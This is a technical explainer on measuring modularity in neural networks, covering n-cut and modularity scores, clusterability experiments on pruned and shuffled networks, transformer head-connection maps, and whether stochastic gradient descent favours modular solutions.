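To measure structural modularity, researchers first turn the network into a weighted graph, a set of points joined by links of different strengths. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats each neuron as a point and links neurons in adjacent layers. Each link's strength is the absolute value of the weight between the two neurons. The graph leaves out biases, the constants added to each neuron's input.

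They then divide the neurons into $k$ groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and compute the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{W(X_i,\bar{X_i})}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)} .$$

$W(X_i,\bar{X_i})$ is the total strength of the links between group $i$ and the rest of the network. The volume $\mathrm{vol}(X_i)$ is the total link strength of each neuron in the group, summed over the group, so a link between two neurons in the group is counted twice. A low n-cut means that only a small share of the groups' link strength goes to neurons outside them.

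Suppose neurons $a$ and $b$ are in one layer, $c$ and $d$ are in the next, and the groups are $\{a,c\}$ and $\{b,d\}$. The links inside the groups, $a$–$c$ and $b$–$d$, have strength 4. The table shows what happens as the cross-links $a$–$d$ and $b$–$c$ get weaker.

| Strength of each cross-link | Strength leaving each group | Volume of each group | n-cut | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0 |
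| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0.5 |

The n-cut divided by the number of groups is the probability that a randomly chosen link leads out of its group. The group is chosen at random first, then one of its link ends, with stronger links more likely to be chosen. Weakening the cross-links from 4 to 1 lowers this probability from 50% to 20%.

The last column is the standard measure in network science,

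$$Q = \sum_i \left(e_i - a_i^2\right),$$

where $e_i$ is the share of all link strength that lies inside group $i$, and $a_i$ is the group's share of the total volume. Random links would put a share of about $a_i^2$ inside the group, so $Q$ measures the excess over chance. It rises with modularity, while the n-cut falls. A search for the highest $Q$ can also choose the number of groups, because a single group containing every neuron scores 0. The same single group would have a perfect n-cut of 0, so with the n-cut the experimenter has to fix the number in advance.

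Both measures need a baseline. The n-cut has no correction for chance, and the correction in $Q$ is calculated as if any two neurons could be linked. In a layered network, only neurons in neighbouring layers are linked, so even an untrained deep network can have a $Q$ above zero if each group consists of a few adjacent layers.

Finding the division with the lowest n-cut is impractical for a large graph. Filan and colleagues use spectral clustering, which finds an approximate solution in three steps:

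1. Put the link strengths in a matrix $A$ and each neuron's total link strength in a diagonal matrix $D$, and compute $L = I - D^{-1}A$.
2. Find the $k$ eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron a number, and strongly linked neurons get similar numbers.
3. Use these $k$ numbers as the neuron's coordinates, and group nearby neurons with k-means.

In the example with cross-links of 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector has the same value for all four neurons. The next eigenvalue is 0.4, and its eigenvector is $+1$ for $a$ and $c$ and $-1$ for $b$ and $d$, which separates the two groups.

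### Trained, untrained and shuffled networks

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) or items of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), gradually pruning 90% of the weights while training continued. They divided each network into 12 groups and compared it with untrained networks and with 50 shuffled copies of itself. Shuffling randomly rearranges the weights within each layer but keeps their values, so any difference between a network and its shuffled copies must come from how the weights are arranged.

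The table gives average n-cuts for the digit networks. Untrained networks scored between 10.2 and 10.4. The L1 and L2 penalties both push weights towards zero during training.

| Training | Before pruning | Shuffled copies | After pruning | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extras | 10.02 | 10.17 | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 8.35 | 9.25 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 10.06 | 2.72 |
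| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 8.34 | 8.60 |

Every network trained without a penalty was more modular than all 50 of its shuffled copies, before and after pruning. But the differences were modest. After dropout and pruning, about 70% of a typical group's link strength led out of the group, compared with 77% in the shuffled copies and 86% in untrained networks.

The penalties had irregular effects. Networks trained with the L1 penalty were much less modular than their shuffled copies. With the L2 penalty, the n-cut was sometimes close to zero because a few neurons had become almost disconnected from the rest, and Filan and colleagues retrained those networks until this stopped happening.

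Pruning a network before measuring its n-cut can change whether it appears modular. In the four-neuron example, magnitude pruning would delete the cross-links of strength 1 first and lower the n-cut from 0.4 to 0, although those links were already weak. Pruning also lowered the n-cut of VGG, a larger image classifier, trained with dropout on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10). Before pruning, its average n-cut was 8.84, compared with 8.28 for the shuffled copies, so it was less modular than chance. After pruning, its average was 6.34, compared with 7.98 for the shuffled copies, and all five networks were more modular than every shuffled copy.

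Filan and colleagues also tested whether the pattern of surviving links explained such results. In some networks trained on digit and clothing images, they shuffled only the non-zero weights, which left the surviving links in place. These copies were more modular than fully shuffled ones but less modular than the trained networks, so both the positions of the links and their strengths contributed.

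Without pruning, six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, were more modular than at least 99 of their 100 shuffled copies. The gaps were again small, with an n-cut 5% below the shuffled average for VGG-16 and 1.4% below it for ResNet-50.

The result doesn't hold for every network. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of this research, used four groups and 320 shuffled copies. Of ten simple networks trained on CIFAR-10 without dropout, only one was more modular than all its shuffled copies, and five were less modular than all of them. With dropout, nine out of ten were more modular.

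Filan and colleagues also tested whether independent subtasks produce groups. They put two digits side by side and asked for the sum of their values (modulo 10), which a network could compute by processing each half separately and combining the results. After pruning, these networks had an n-cut of 8.46, against 9.18 for their shuffled copies. When both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it, the n-cuts were 8.92 and 9.04. With pictures of clothing, the sum task again produced a larger gap from the shuffled copies than the naming task did, but not a lower n-cut. Training on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines gave n-cuts between those for the two datasets alone, which is evidence against the idea that networks set aside a region for each type of input.

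### Networks trained on random labels

Training might group connections simply by updating the weights many times, or it might do so only when the network learns something. To distinguish between these explanations, Filan and colleagues used images made of random pixels, each with a random label. Such data contain no pattern, so a network can fit them only by memorising each image.

In the first experiment, networks trained for 20 passes over 60,000 random images and never did better than chance. In the second, they trained for 1,000 passes over the images and still did no better than chance. In the third, they trained on only 3,000 images and memorised all the labels. The table gives average n-cuts for networks trained without dropout, with the digit networks for comparison.

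| Training data | Training accuracy | Before pruning | After pruning | Shuffled after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 random images, 20 passes | 10% | 10.29 | 9.34 | 9.33 |
| 60,000 random images, 1,000 passes | 10% | 10.27 | 9.33 | 9.33 |
| 3,000 random images | 100% | 10.09 | 8.75 | 9.15 |
| MNIST digits | 100% | 10.02 | 8.88 | 9.18 |

The n-cut of the networks that learned nothing stayed within the range of untrained networks until pruning. Pruning lowered it, but only to the level of their shuffled copies, so the drop came from having fewer links. All ten memorising networks ended up more modular than their shuffled copies, by about as much as the digit networks were.

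The number of updates can't explain this difference. With 128 images per update, 1,000 passes through 60,000 images take about 470,000 updates, while the memorising networks had received only about 2,400 before pruning began. Dropout had increased modularity on real images, but here it mostly prevented memorisation, with an average accuracy of 21%. Only six of the ten networks were more modular than their shuffled copies.

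The evidence is weaker for networks that have not been pruned. In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, the memorising networks scored 2.46 before pruning, slightly less modular than untrained networks (2.30–2.45), and became unusually modular only after pruning. The 2021 paper found a small effect before pruning, using 12 groups instead of four.

These experiments are good evidence against the idea that SGD (here, its variant Adam) groups connections whatever the data. They don't show whether SGD tends to find modular solutions rather than others that fit equally well, because Filan and colleagues didn't compare SGD with another way of fitting the same labels.

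### Do the groups have distinct jobs?

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested such groups by ablation. They split each group by layer, removed the neurons in each part, and compared the damage with that from removing 19 random sets of the same size from the same layer. More of the parts than expected were among the most damaging sets. On average, removing a part did more damage than removing a random set in VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but less in a similar network trained on CIFAR-10.

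They also generated images to activate all the neurons in a group as strongly as possible. This usually produced stronger activation in the groups than in random sets of neurons, so neurons in a group tend to respond to related visual features. But the groups did not specialise in classes of object. Removing a group generally harmed performance more evenly across classes than removing a random set did.

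Grouping whole neurons may hide some of the specialisation. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue that two functions can use the same neurons but different weights, so they looked for modules among individual weights. They froze a trained network and trained a mask that keeps or removes each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. Training the mask on one subtask leaves the weights that the subtask needs. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered for only one class, which Hod and colleagues' method had not revealed.

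Their clearest experiment required a network to add two pairs of numbers, $a+b$ and $c+d$ (modulo 100), with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. An efficient network would learn addition once and use it for both pairs. The table shows the results for a simple feedforward network.

| Weights removed | Accuracy on $a+b$ | Accuracy on $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Those needed for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
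| Those needed for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, and each copy is connected only to its own inputs and outputs. This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same operation, so a double dissociation doesn't prove that two parts compute different things. The separate connections also mean that an engineer can't delete either copy as redundant.

In a network trained to add or multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden ones. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on how similar the operations are. They found a similar lack of reuse in small transformers that translated commands into sequences of actions. The transformers used some weights only for particular combinations of commands, although the same rules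 applied to all combinations.

Groups may also consist of neurons that are near-copies of each other. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022) trained 249 small digit classifiers and grouped neurons by similarity of function, choosing the groups with the highest $Q$. They used upstream measures of similarity, based on whether two neurons respond to the same inputs, and downstream measures, based on whether they affect the output in the same way. The two kinds of measure produced largely different groups. This difference already existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

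Dropout raised $Q$ more than L1 or L2 penalties did, although Lange and colleagues had expected it to lower $Q$ by spreading functions over many neurons. The number of groups barely changed, so they infer that dropout made the neurons within each group more alike. They suggest that this may also explain why dropout lowered the n-cut in Filan and colleagues' networks, which would mean that some of the apparent modularity in those networks is redundancy.

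### What counts as a connection in a transformer?

No single weight joins a neuron in layer 3 of a transformer to an attention head in layer 10. Both connect to the residual stream, so a graph of the raw weights links every component to every other through the same few thousand dimensions. Wang instead measures how well the directions that one component writes to the stream match the directions that a later component reads from it:

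$$C = \frac{\lVert RW\rVert_F}{\lVert R\rVert_F\,\lVert W\rVert_F},$$

where $W$ is the writer's output matrix, $R$ is the reader's input matrix, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two neurons, $C$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between the writing and reading directions. For randomly oriented components, the average of $C^2$ is $1/d$ in a stream of $d$ dimensions.

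Wang computed $C$ for seven models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Wang knows of no earlier map of an entire transformer. In each model, 70–89% of head pairs were more than two standard deviations from chance; some matched unusually well and others unusually badly. In untrained models, only 2–3% of pairs were that far from chance in either direction. In two Pythia models, unusually strong links emerged within the first 1,000 training steps, and unusually weak ones emerged between steps 1,000 and 4,000.

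In GPT-2, Wang kept the 1,051 strongest links between the 144 heads and used the Louvain algorithm, which searches for a high $Q$, to divide the heads into five groups. The algorithm's result can vary between runs, so Bhandari and colleagues ran it 100 times on their network of weight matrices and combined the results. Wang's groups were stable over ten runs. Each spanned at least eight of the 12 layers, so deleting one layer would remove heads from several groups.

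One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads. Ablating it removed 94.7% of the model's gain from seeing a repeated block of tokens, compared with 1.9% for similar random sets of heads. This is the best evidence so far that groups in a language model's weights can correspond to an ability, but Wang tested only this group and didn't establish what the other four groups do.

A map of the weights shows only which components could pass information to each other. Attention determines which tokens exchange information, and the model recalculates it for every text. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, therefore grouped heads by their activity, placing heads together if they focused sharply on a single token in the same texts. Xu then zeroed one group at a time and compared the damage with that from zeroing random sets of heads.

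The groups passed this test in two ordinary models with about a billion weights each. In one case, zeroing five heads in the first layer of OLMo 1B raised the loss by 1.85, compared with an average of 0.60 for random sets from that layer. But the intact model answered only 1% of those prompts correctly, so this case provides little evidence about a working ability. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, the grouping was stronger than chance, yet zeroing the chosen group improved the model's predictions, so heads can evidently be active together without doing a useful job together.

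Another problem is that weights can change without changing what the network computes. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Doubling its incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same. Suppose such a neuron has an incoming link of strength 4 from its own group and an outgoing link of strength 4 to another group, so half of its link strength crosses the boundary between groups. After the rescaling, the links have strengths 8 and 2, and 20% crosses. When Filan and colleagues trained networks to have a low n-cut, they fixed the scale of each neuron, which stops training from lowering the score this way.

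Similarly, rotating the axes of the vectors that an attention head copies, and adjusting its output matrix to match, changes the individual weights but not the head's output. Neither change affects Wang's measure.

Even a measure that handles rescaling and rotation can count links that carry no information, such as those from a neuron that is never active. One alternative is to measure how much information one part of a network, $B$, sends to another, $C$. Ordinary mutual information, which measures how much the activity of one part reveals about the other, isn't suitable. A part that detects Russian and a part that detects the Cyrillic alphabet would have high mutual information even if neither sent the other anything. A proposal from 2022 uses interventions instead:

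$$I(B\to C)=\sum_{b,c}P(b)\,P(c\mid \mathrm{do}(B=b))\,\log_2\frac{P(c\mid \mathrm{do}(B=b))}{P(c)} .$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(B=b)$ means that the experimenter sets the activity of $B$ to $b$, a value drawn from its usual range regardless of the current input. If setting $B$ does not change how often $C$ takes each of its values, the result is zero.

The proposed modules are the two parts that exchange the least information. The modularity score is the ratio of the average exchange, taken over all possible divisions, to this minimum. The proposal applies the information measure only to a simple thought experiment and leaves open whether the parts should consist of neurons or of directions in activity space. The score would also be hard to compute, because GPT-2's 144 attention heads alone allow about $10^{43}$ divisions into two parts. An experimenter would have to estimate the average from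 a small sample and could never be sure of having found the minimum.

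## Does stochastic gradient descent favour modular solutions?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) probably does not favour modular solutions by itself. In the cleanest experiment so far, researchers used gradient descent to train a network on four unrelated functions, and the hidden layers mixed all four. Separate modules appeared when the researchers added noise that grew with each neuron's activity. SGD's better-supported implicit biases are towards networks with fewer distinct neurons and towards pathways that serve several tasks at once, and neither favours modules. Most of this evidence comes from small networks and from theory about linear ones, so it bears only indirectly on language models.

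### What the claim means

Finding modules in a trained network doesn't show that SGD favours them. Perhaps nearly every network that fits the data is modular, and any training method would have found one. Let $S$ be the set of weight settings that reach some low loss, and let $M$ be the modular ones among them. SGD favours modular solutions if

$$P(\text{SGD ends in } M \mid \text{SGD ends in } S) \;>\; \frac{\mathrm{vol}(M)}{\mathrm{vol}(S)} .$$

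The volume of a set of weights is the probability that weights drawn at random from the initialisation distribution fall in that set.

SGD favours modular solutions if it finds them more often than they occur among all the networks that fit the training data. Suppose one in a million of those networks is modular, and SGD finds a modular one 1% of the time. SGD then favours modularity by a factor of 10,000, even though 99% of the networks it finds are not modular. If instead 90% of the networks that fit are modular and SGD finds a modular one 80% of the time, it disfavours modularity, even though most of the networks it finds are modular.

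Nobody can measure the right-hand side for a large network, because random weights almost never fit the data. Researchers usually settle for a weaker test, in which they look for modules after plain gradient descent, then change one other part of the training setup and look again.

| Ingredient | What it is | How to test it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | Repeated small moves that lower the loss | Train on all the data at once, without noise or penalties |
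| Batch noise | Random differences between one batch and the next | Change the batch size or the learning rate (the size of each step) |
| Weight decay | A pull on every weight towards zero | Switch it off |
| Architecture | The available connections and the neurons' nonlinear function | Remove connections or replace the function |
| Data | The tasks, and how far they can be separated | Keep the network and change the tasks |

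SGD itself consists only of gradient steps and batch noise. If modules need something else to form, it is misleading to credit SGD with them.

### Hidden layers that do not divide

Researchers in the 1990s often trained one small network on two tasks and checked whether its hidden neurons split into two groups. In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, Bullinaria (2001) treats it as well known that the hidden layer tends to become fully distributed under standard gradient descent, with no modules emerging on their own. He cites a 1995 paper by Plaut and an earlier one of his own.

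One reason to expect training to favour modular solutions is that a hidden neuron serving two tasks can receive conflicting updates. If the error on one task would raise a weight by 0.3 and the error on the other would lower it by 0.2, the weight rises by 0.1, which suits neither task. Separate groups of neurons would avoid this conflict, but Bullinaria argues that an efficient learning algorithm should be able to deal with it anyway.

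He then tested whether separation helps learning. A network with 18 hidden neurons received one of nine patterns at one of nine positions on a 25-cell grid, and had to output both the pattern and its position. In a simulated population of 200 such networks, inherited settings determined how many hidden neurons connected to the pattern output, the position output or both. Each network learned by gradient descent during its lifetime, and those that learned best tended to have offspring.

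When the networks learned by minimising squared error, the population evolved two almost entirely separate groups of hidden neurons. When they minimised cross-entropy, another standard measure of error, every hidden neuron ended up connected to both outputs, and these networks learned better than the modular ones. With 36 hidden neurons, the squared-error populations sometimes evolved modules and sometimes didn't, depending on the random seed.

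Language models learn by minimising cross-entropy. An experiment with 81 images undermines the assumption that separate modules must make two unrelated tasks easier to learn, though it is too small to settle anything about language models.

### How rare are modular solutions?

Modular networks are a tiny fraction of all possible networks. For example, two neighbouring layers of 32 neurons each are joined by 1,024 weights. If the neurons form four separate groups, each with eight neurons from each layer, only 256 of those weights lie inside a group, and the other 768 must be close to zero. If each weight independently has a one in ten chance of being small enough, the probability that all 768 are is $10^{-768}$. There are about $10^{17}$ ways to divide each layer into four groups of eight, but the probability is still negligible if any of these groupings is allowed.

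This count covers all weight settings, while the claim about SGD concerns only those that fit the data. A network that mixes unrelated signals has to unmix them exactly in a later layer, which is also a demanding condition. Modular networks could therefore be much more common among good fits than among random networks. They are probably still rare, because there are many ways to mix signals and then unmix them.

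### Four functions in one network

Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, gave gradient descent a task in which modules were an obvious solution. The network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output was a different random function of one input:

$$y_1=f_1(x_1),\quad y_2=f_2(x_2),\quad y_3=f_3(x_3),\quad y_4=f_4(x_4).$$

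The network had three fully connected hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The neurons used a leaky ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. The network's inputs were independent of each other, so nothing in the data linked $x_1$ to $y_2$.

During training, Qian and colleagues added random noise $\eta$ to each neuron's activity $h$. The average noise was zero, and its variance depended on the activity:

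$$\langle \eta^2\rangle = \sigma^2\,|h|^{\alpha} .$$

With $\alpha=0$ (additive noise), every neuron gets the same amount of noise. With $\alpha=1$ (Poisson noise), the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the neuron's activity, as it roughly does in some biological neurons. With $\alpha=2$ (multiplicative noise), the typical size of the noise grows in proportion to the activity. The neurons in each layer were then grouped by the similarity of their incoming weights, and the eigenvalues of the resulting graph were used to count the groups.

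| Training condition | Four modules? |
|---|---|
| No noise | No |
| Additive noise | No |
| Poisson noise | Yes |
| Multiplicative noise | Yes |
| L2 penalty on the weights, no noise | No |
| Dropout of 5% of neurons | Yes |
| Multiplicative noise, linear neurons without biases | No |

The condition without noise comes closest to testing gradient steps alone, and it produced no modules even though the task divided perfectly into four parts. The L2 penalty has the same effect as weight decay in plain gradient descent, so weight decay didn't help either. Dropout counts as multiplicative noise. Switching a neuron off with probability $p$ changes its activity $h$ by $-h$ in a fraction $p$ of the training steps, so the mean squared change is $p\,h^2$.

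Stronger noise made the modules more distinct but the predictions worse. The main experiments used $\sigma=0.1$, which roughly balanced the two effects.

### A worked example with two neurons

The noise matters because it adds to the error. In a network with one hidden layer, the expected extra squared error on a given input is

$$\Delta L=\sigma^2\sum_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ji}^2\Big)\,|h_i|^{\alpha},$$

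where $h_i$ is the activity of hidden neuron $i$ and $w_{ji}$ is the weight from it to output $j$. Neurons that are both active and strongly connected to the output cost the most. Gradient descent can lower this cost by finding a solution that needs less activity.

The smallest useful case has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and two ReLU neurons. The network only has to reproduce its inputs. A modular code gives each input its own neuron:

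$$h=(x_1,\;x_2).$$

A mixed code uses both neurons for both inputs:

$$h=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,(x_1+x_2,\;\;x_1-x_2+1).$$

The output layer can undo the mixing, because $x_1=(h_1+h_2)/\sqrt2-\tfrac12$ and $x_2=(h_1-h_2)/\sqrt2+\tfrac12$. Both codes therefore fit perfectly. In each code, the squared weights entering a hidden neuron add up to 1, and so do those leaving it, so an L2 penalty is the same for both. Additive noise doesn't favour either code, since $\alpha=0$ removes the activity from the formula.

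With $\alpha=2$, the cost of each input is $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared activities.

| Inputs | Modular activities | Sum of squares | Mixed activities | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0.71 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.71, 1.41 | 2.5 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.71, 0 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.41, 0.71 | 2.5 |
| Average | | 1 | | 1.5 |

Noise adds 50% more squared error to the mixed code than to the modular one. With $\sigma=0.1$, it adds 0.015 to the mixed code's error and 0.010 to the modular code's. Under Poisson noise ($\alpha=1$), the average increase is $1.41\sigma^2$ for the mixed code and $\sigma^2$ for the modular one.

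The mixed code's extra penalty under multiplicative noise comes entirely from the constant 1 in the second neuron. Without it, that neuron's input would be negative when $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, and a ReLU would output 0 and lose the information. A linear neuron can output negative numbers, so it doesn't need the constant. Without the constant, the mixed code is a rotation of the inputs, and its squared activities add up to $x_1^2+x_2^2$, as in the modular code. This agrees with the experiment, in which multiplicative noise produced no modules in a linear network.

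Modules can form without the randomness. Qian and colleagues also trained networks without noise but with a penalty on the same quantity, the squared outgoing weights multiplied by the squared activity, and four modules appeared again. The same penalty produced much weaker modules with saturating functions such as tanh, whose output levels off for large inputs.

With the penalty, the network also formed modules when part of the task required mixing. In one version, the functions applied to combinations of two of the inputs, so the network had to mix those two first. It did so in the first layer, which had three modules, and kept four separate modules in the later layers. When the task required mixing the outputs of two functions, the network mixed them only in its last layer.

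### Batch noise, dropout and the amount of data

None of this shows that ordinary SGD has a bias towards modules. Batch noise affects the weight updates, whereas the noise in these experiments affects the activities. A designer has to add activity noise, usually as dropout, and some language models, such as Pythia, are trained without dropout. The result does offer a second possible reason why dropout made Filan and colleagues' image classifiers more modular, in addition to Lange and colleagues' near-identical neurons.

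Even with the right penalty, modules need a lot of data. To learn that $y_1$ doesn't depend on $x_2$, a network needs training examples that are close together and differ in $x_2$. If one input takes about $m$ examples to cover, Qian and colleagues estimate that $D$ independent inputs take a number proportional to

$$D\,m^{D} .$$

With $m=5$ and a proportionality constant of 1, this gives 50 examples for two inputs, 2,500 for four and about 3.1 million for eight. The measured threshold also grew exponentially with $D$. A network that already had the right modules could split the task into separate one-input problems and would need only about $m$ examples.

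On this estimate, a model with hundreds of independent abilities could never be trained on enough text to separate them all. But the estimate assumes that the learner treats any dependence between inputs and outputs as possible, and abilities in language don't resemble independent numerical inputs. For example, sentences about chess rarely depend on French grammar, and many texts involve only one of the two.

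### Networks that divide without a penalty

In other experiments, specialised groups formed during training on several tasks, without any penalty designed to produce them. In *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, Yang, Joglekar and colleagues trained each recurrent network on 20 tasks involving abilities such as working memory and decision-making. After training, the neurons formed clusters that specialised in different cognitive processes. The networks could also carry out some tasks by combining the instructions for others, which suggests that they reused common parts.

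Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, found that networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed separate systems for the two. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees. Dobs and colleagues describe a widespread tendency for optimisation to produce functional specialisation without built-in biases towards particular tasks. Johnston and Fusi, in *Modular representations emerge in neural networks trained to perform context-dependent tasks*, report a similar outcome in networks trained on tasks where the right response depends on the context.

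These results limit the older conclusion that gradient descent always leaves hidden layers fully distributed. Functional specialisation can emerge from ordinary training, as it also seems to in the large language models that Han and colleagues tested. The results conflict less than they appear to with those of Qian and colleagues, who looked for groups of connections and had their network compute all four functions on every input. The recurrent networks performed one task per trial, so a neuron could be active in some tasks and silent in others.

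But the experiments can't separate the effect of SGD from that of the data. Photographs of faces and chairs contain different shapes, and the most accurate networks may need different features for each. If so, any method that found an accurate network would find specialised neurons. Yang and colleagues also report that clusters emerge only under certain conditions, so training on many tasks isn't always enough to produce them. In the toy networks of *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, specialisation emerged only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and mostly when the network had few resources.

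### What batch noise does

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) shows that batch noise can push networks towards solutions in which neurons vanish or become copies of each other.

Once training reaches either outcome, stochastic gradient descent cannot leave it. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its nonlinear function gives 0 for an input of 0, then the gradient of those weights is zero on every batch, so the weights stay at zero. Similarly, two neurons in the same layer with identical incoming and outgoing weights receive identical updates, so they stay identical.

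Noise can pull the weights into such a trap even when the average gradient pushes them out. Suppose that each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the expected weight grows by 5% per step. But a typical weight is multiplied by each factor about equally often, and $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so it shrinks by about 5% per step and ends up near zero. The average still grows because a few weights become enormous.

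In continuous time, Chen and colleagues describe a weight $\theta$ near the trap by

$$d\theta=\mu\,\theta\,dt+\zeta\,\theta\,dB,$$

where $\mu$ is the rate at which the average gradient pushes the weight away from zero, $\zeta$ is the strength of the noise and $dB$ is a random step. The noise is proportional to $\theta$ because it disappears inside the trap. The logarithm of the weight then drifts at the rate $\mu-\zeta^2/2$. If $\mu<\zeta^2/2$, the weight collapses to zero, although the training loss would be lower if it grew. A higher learning rate strengthens the noise, and in the theory so does a smaller batch.

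To look for this in practice, Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and counted the distinct neurons in each layer. They left out neurons with very small weights and counted near-identical neurons as one. Many layers contained large clusters of near-copies. Training at a higher learning rate, or for longer at a high rate, usually left fewer distinct neurons. Networks trained for longer at a high rate were also more accurate on new images once the rate was lowered.

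Changing the batch size had complex effects, whereas the theory would predict that smaller batches simply strengthen the collapse. The role of learning rate is therefore better established than that of batch noise itself. Chen and colleagues leave transformers out of their formal analysis for simplicity, but expect much of the theory to apply to them.

This mechanism explains redundancy better than specialisation. If two neurons are identical, deleting one and doubling the outgoing weights of the other leaves the network's output unchanged.

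### Why a simple network need not be modular

Vanishing neurons make a network sparser, and identical neurons lower the rank of its weight matrices. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent signals that it can pass on. Theorists have found several implicit biases towards sparse or low-rank networks, and it is tempting to count them as biases towards modules. They are different properties, as two small matrices show:

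$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
B=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Matrix $A$ connects every input equally to every output and has rank 1, the lowest possible for a nonzero matrix. Matrix $B$ is perfectly modular and has rank 4, the highest possible. A network that must keep four independent signals apart needs at least rank 4, and mixing the signals reversibly leaves the rank at 4. A preference for low rank therefore would not make SGD favour separate modules over a mixture.

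Sparsity is closer to modularity, because modules require many missing connections. But the missing connections also have to be in the right places. Suppose eight outputs each connect to two of eight inputs, for 16 connections in total. If outputs 1 and 2 connect to inputs 1 and 2, outputs 3 and 4 connect to inputs 3 and 4, and so on, the network has four separate modules. If output 1 connects to inputs 1 and 2, output 2 connects to inputs 2 and 3, and so on until output 8 connects to inputs 8 and 1, the 16 connections form a single ring with no separate modules.

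In one of Qian and colleagues' experiments, a linear network with an L1 penalty learned sparse connections that didn't form modules. Filan and colleagues' digit classifiers likewise became sparse but not modular under this penalty.

### Broad basins

Another argument for a bias towards modules concerns the shape of the loss. A minimum lies in a broad basin if the weights can move a long way from it without raising the loss much. Broad basins take up more of weight space, so training with some randomness may be more likely to end in one.

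Near a minimum with $n$ weights and Hessian $H$, the region in which the loss rises by less than $\epsilon$ has a volume proportional to

$$\frac{\epsilon^{\,n/2}}{\sqrt{\det H}} .$$

The determinant is small if the loss hardly curves in some directions. If the loss doesn't curve at all in some directions, the formula no longer applies, and the number of these flat directions matters most.

In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) give a heuristic argument that modular networks are likely to have more of this freedom. If two parts of a network don't interact, a change that is harmless in one part stays harmless whatever happens in the other. Connections between the parts can remove some of this freedom.

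The volume formula doesn't clearly favour modules, however. Consider two weights with

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \det H=1-c^2,$$

where $c$ measures how similar the two weights' effects on the output are. If the effects are unrelated, as they would be for weights in separate modules, $c$ is 0 and the determinant is 1. If $c=0.9$, the determinant is 0.19 and the basin is 2.3 times as large. Raising one weight and lowering the other then nearly cancels out, so the pair can move a long way at little cost.

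Weights overlap when they have almost the same effect, which makes them close to duplicates. If the curvature of each weight is held fixed, more overlap makes a basin broader. A preference for broad basins could therefore produce redundancy as easily as modules, and which effect is larger in a real network is an empirical question.

### Faster learning favours shared pathways

Training could also favour solutions that develop faster. If a network contains the beginnings of two solutions, the one that develops faster reduces the error first and leaves little error to drive the other's development.

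In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) work this out for gated linear networks, whose neurons are linear but whose pathways switch on and off depending on the input. In their main example, a network has $M$ groups of inputs and $M$ groups of outputs, and each task is to send a signal from one input group to one output group, so there are $M^2$ possible tasks, or routes. The network could give every route its own hidden pathway, or send several routes through the same one.

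If $P$ routes share a hidden pathway and the network trains on all $M^2$ routes, the strengths of the weights grow according to

$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{\sqrt P}{M^2}\,B_1B_2\,E,\qquad
\tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=\frac{P}{M^2}\,B_1^2\,E .$$

Here $B_1$ is the strength of the input and output weights, $B_2$ is that of the hidden weights, $E$ is the remaining error and $\tau$ sets the time scale. With $M=10$, a pathway for a single route has $P=1$, and one shared by all routes has $P=100$. If both start from the same weights and error, the shared pathway's hidden weights grow 100 times as fast, and its input and output weights grow 10 times as fast. The shared pathway learns faster because it gets a useful gradient from every route's examples instead of only one route's.

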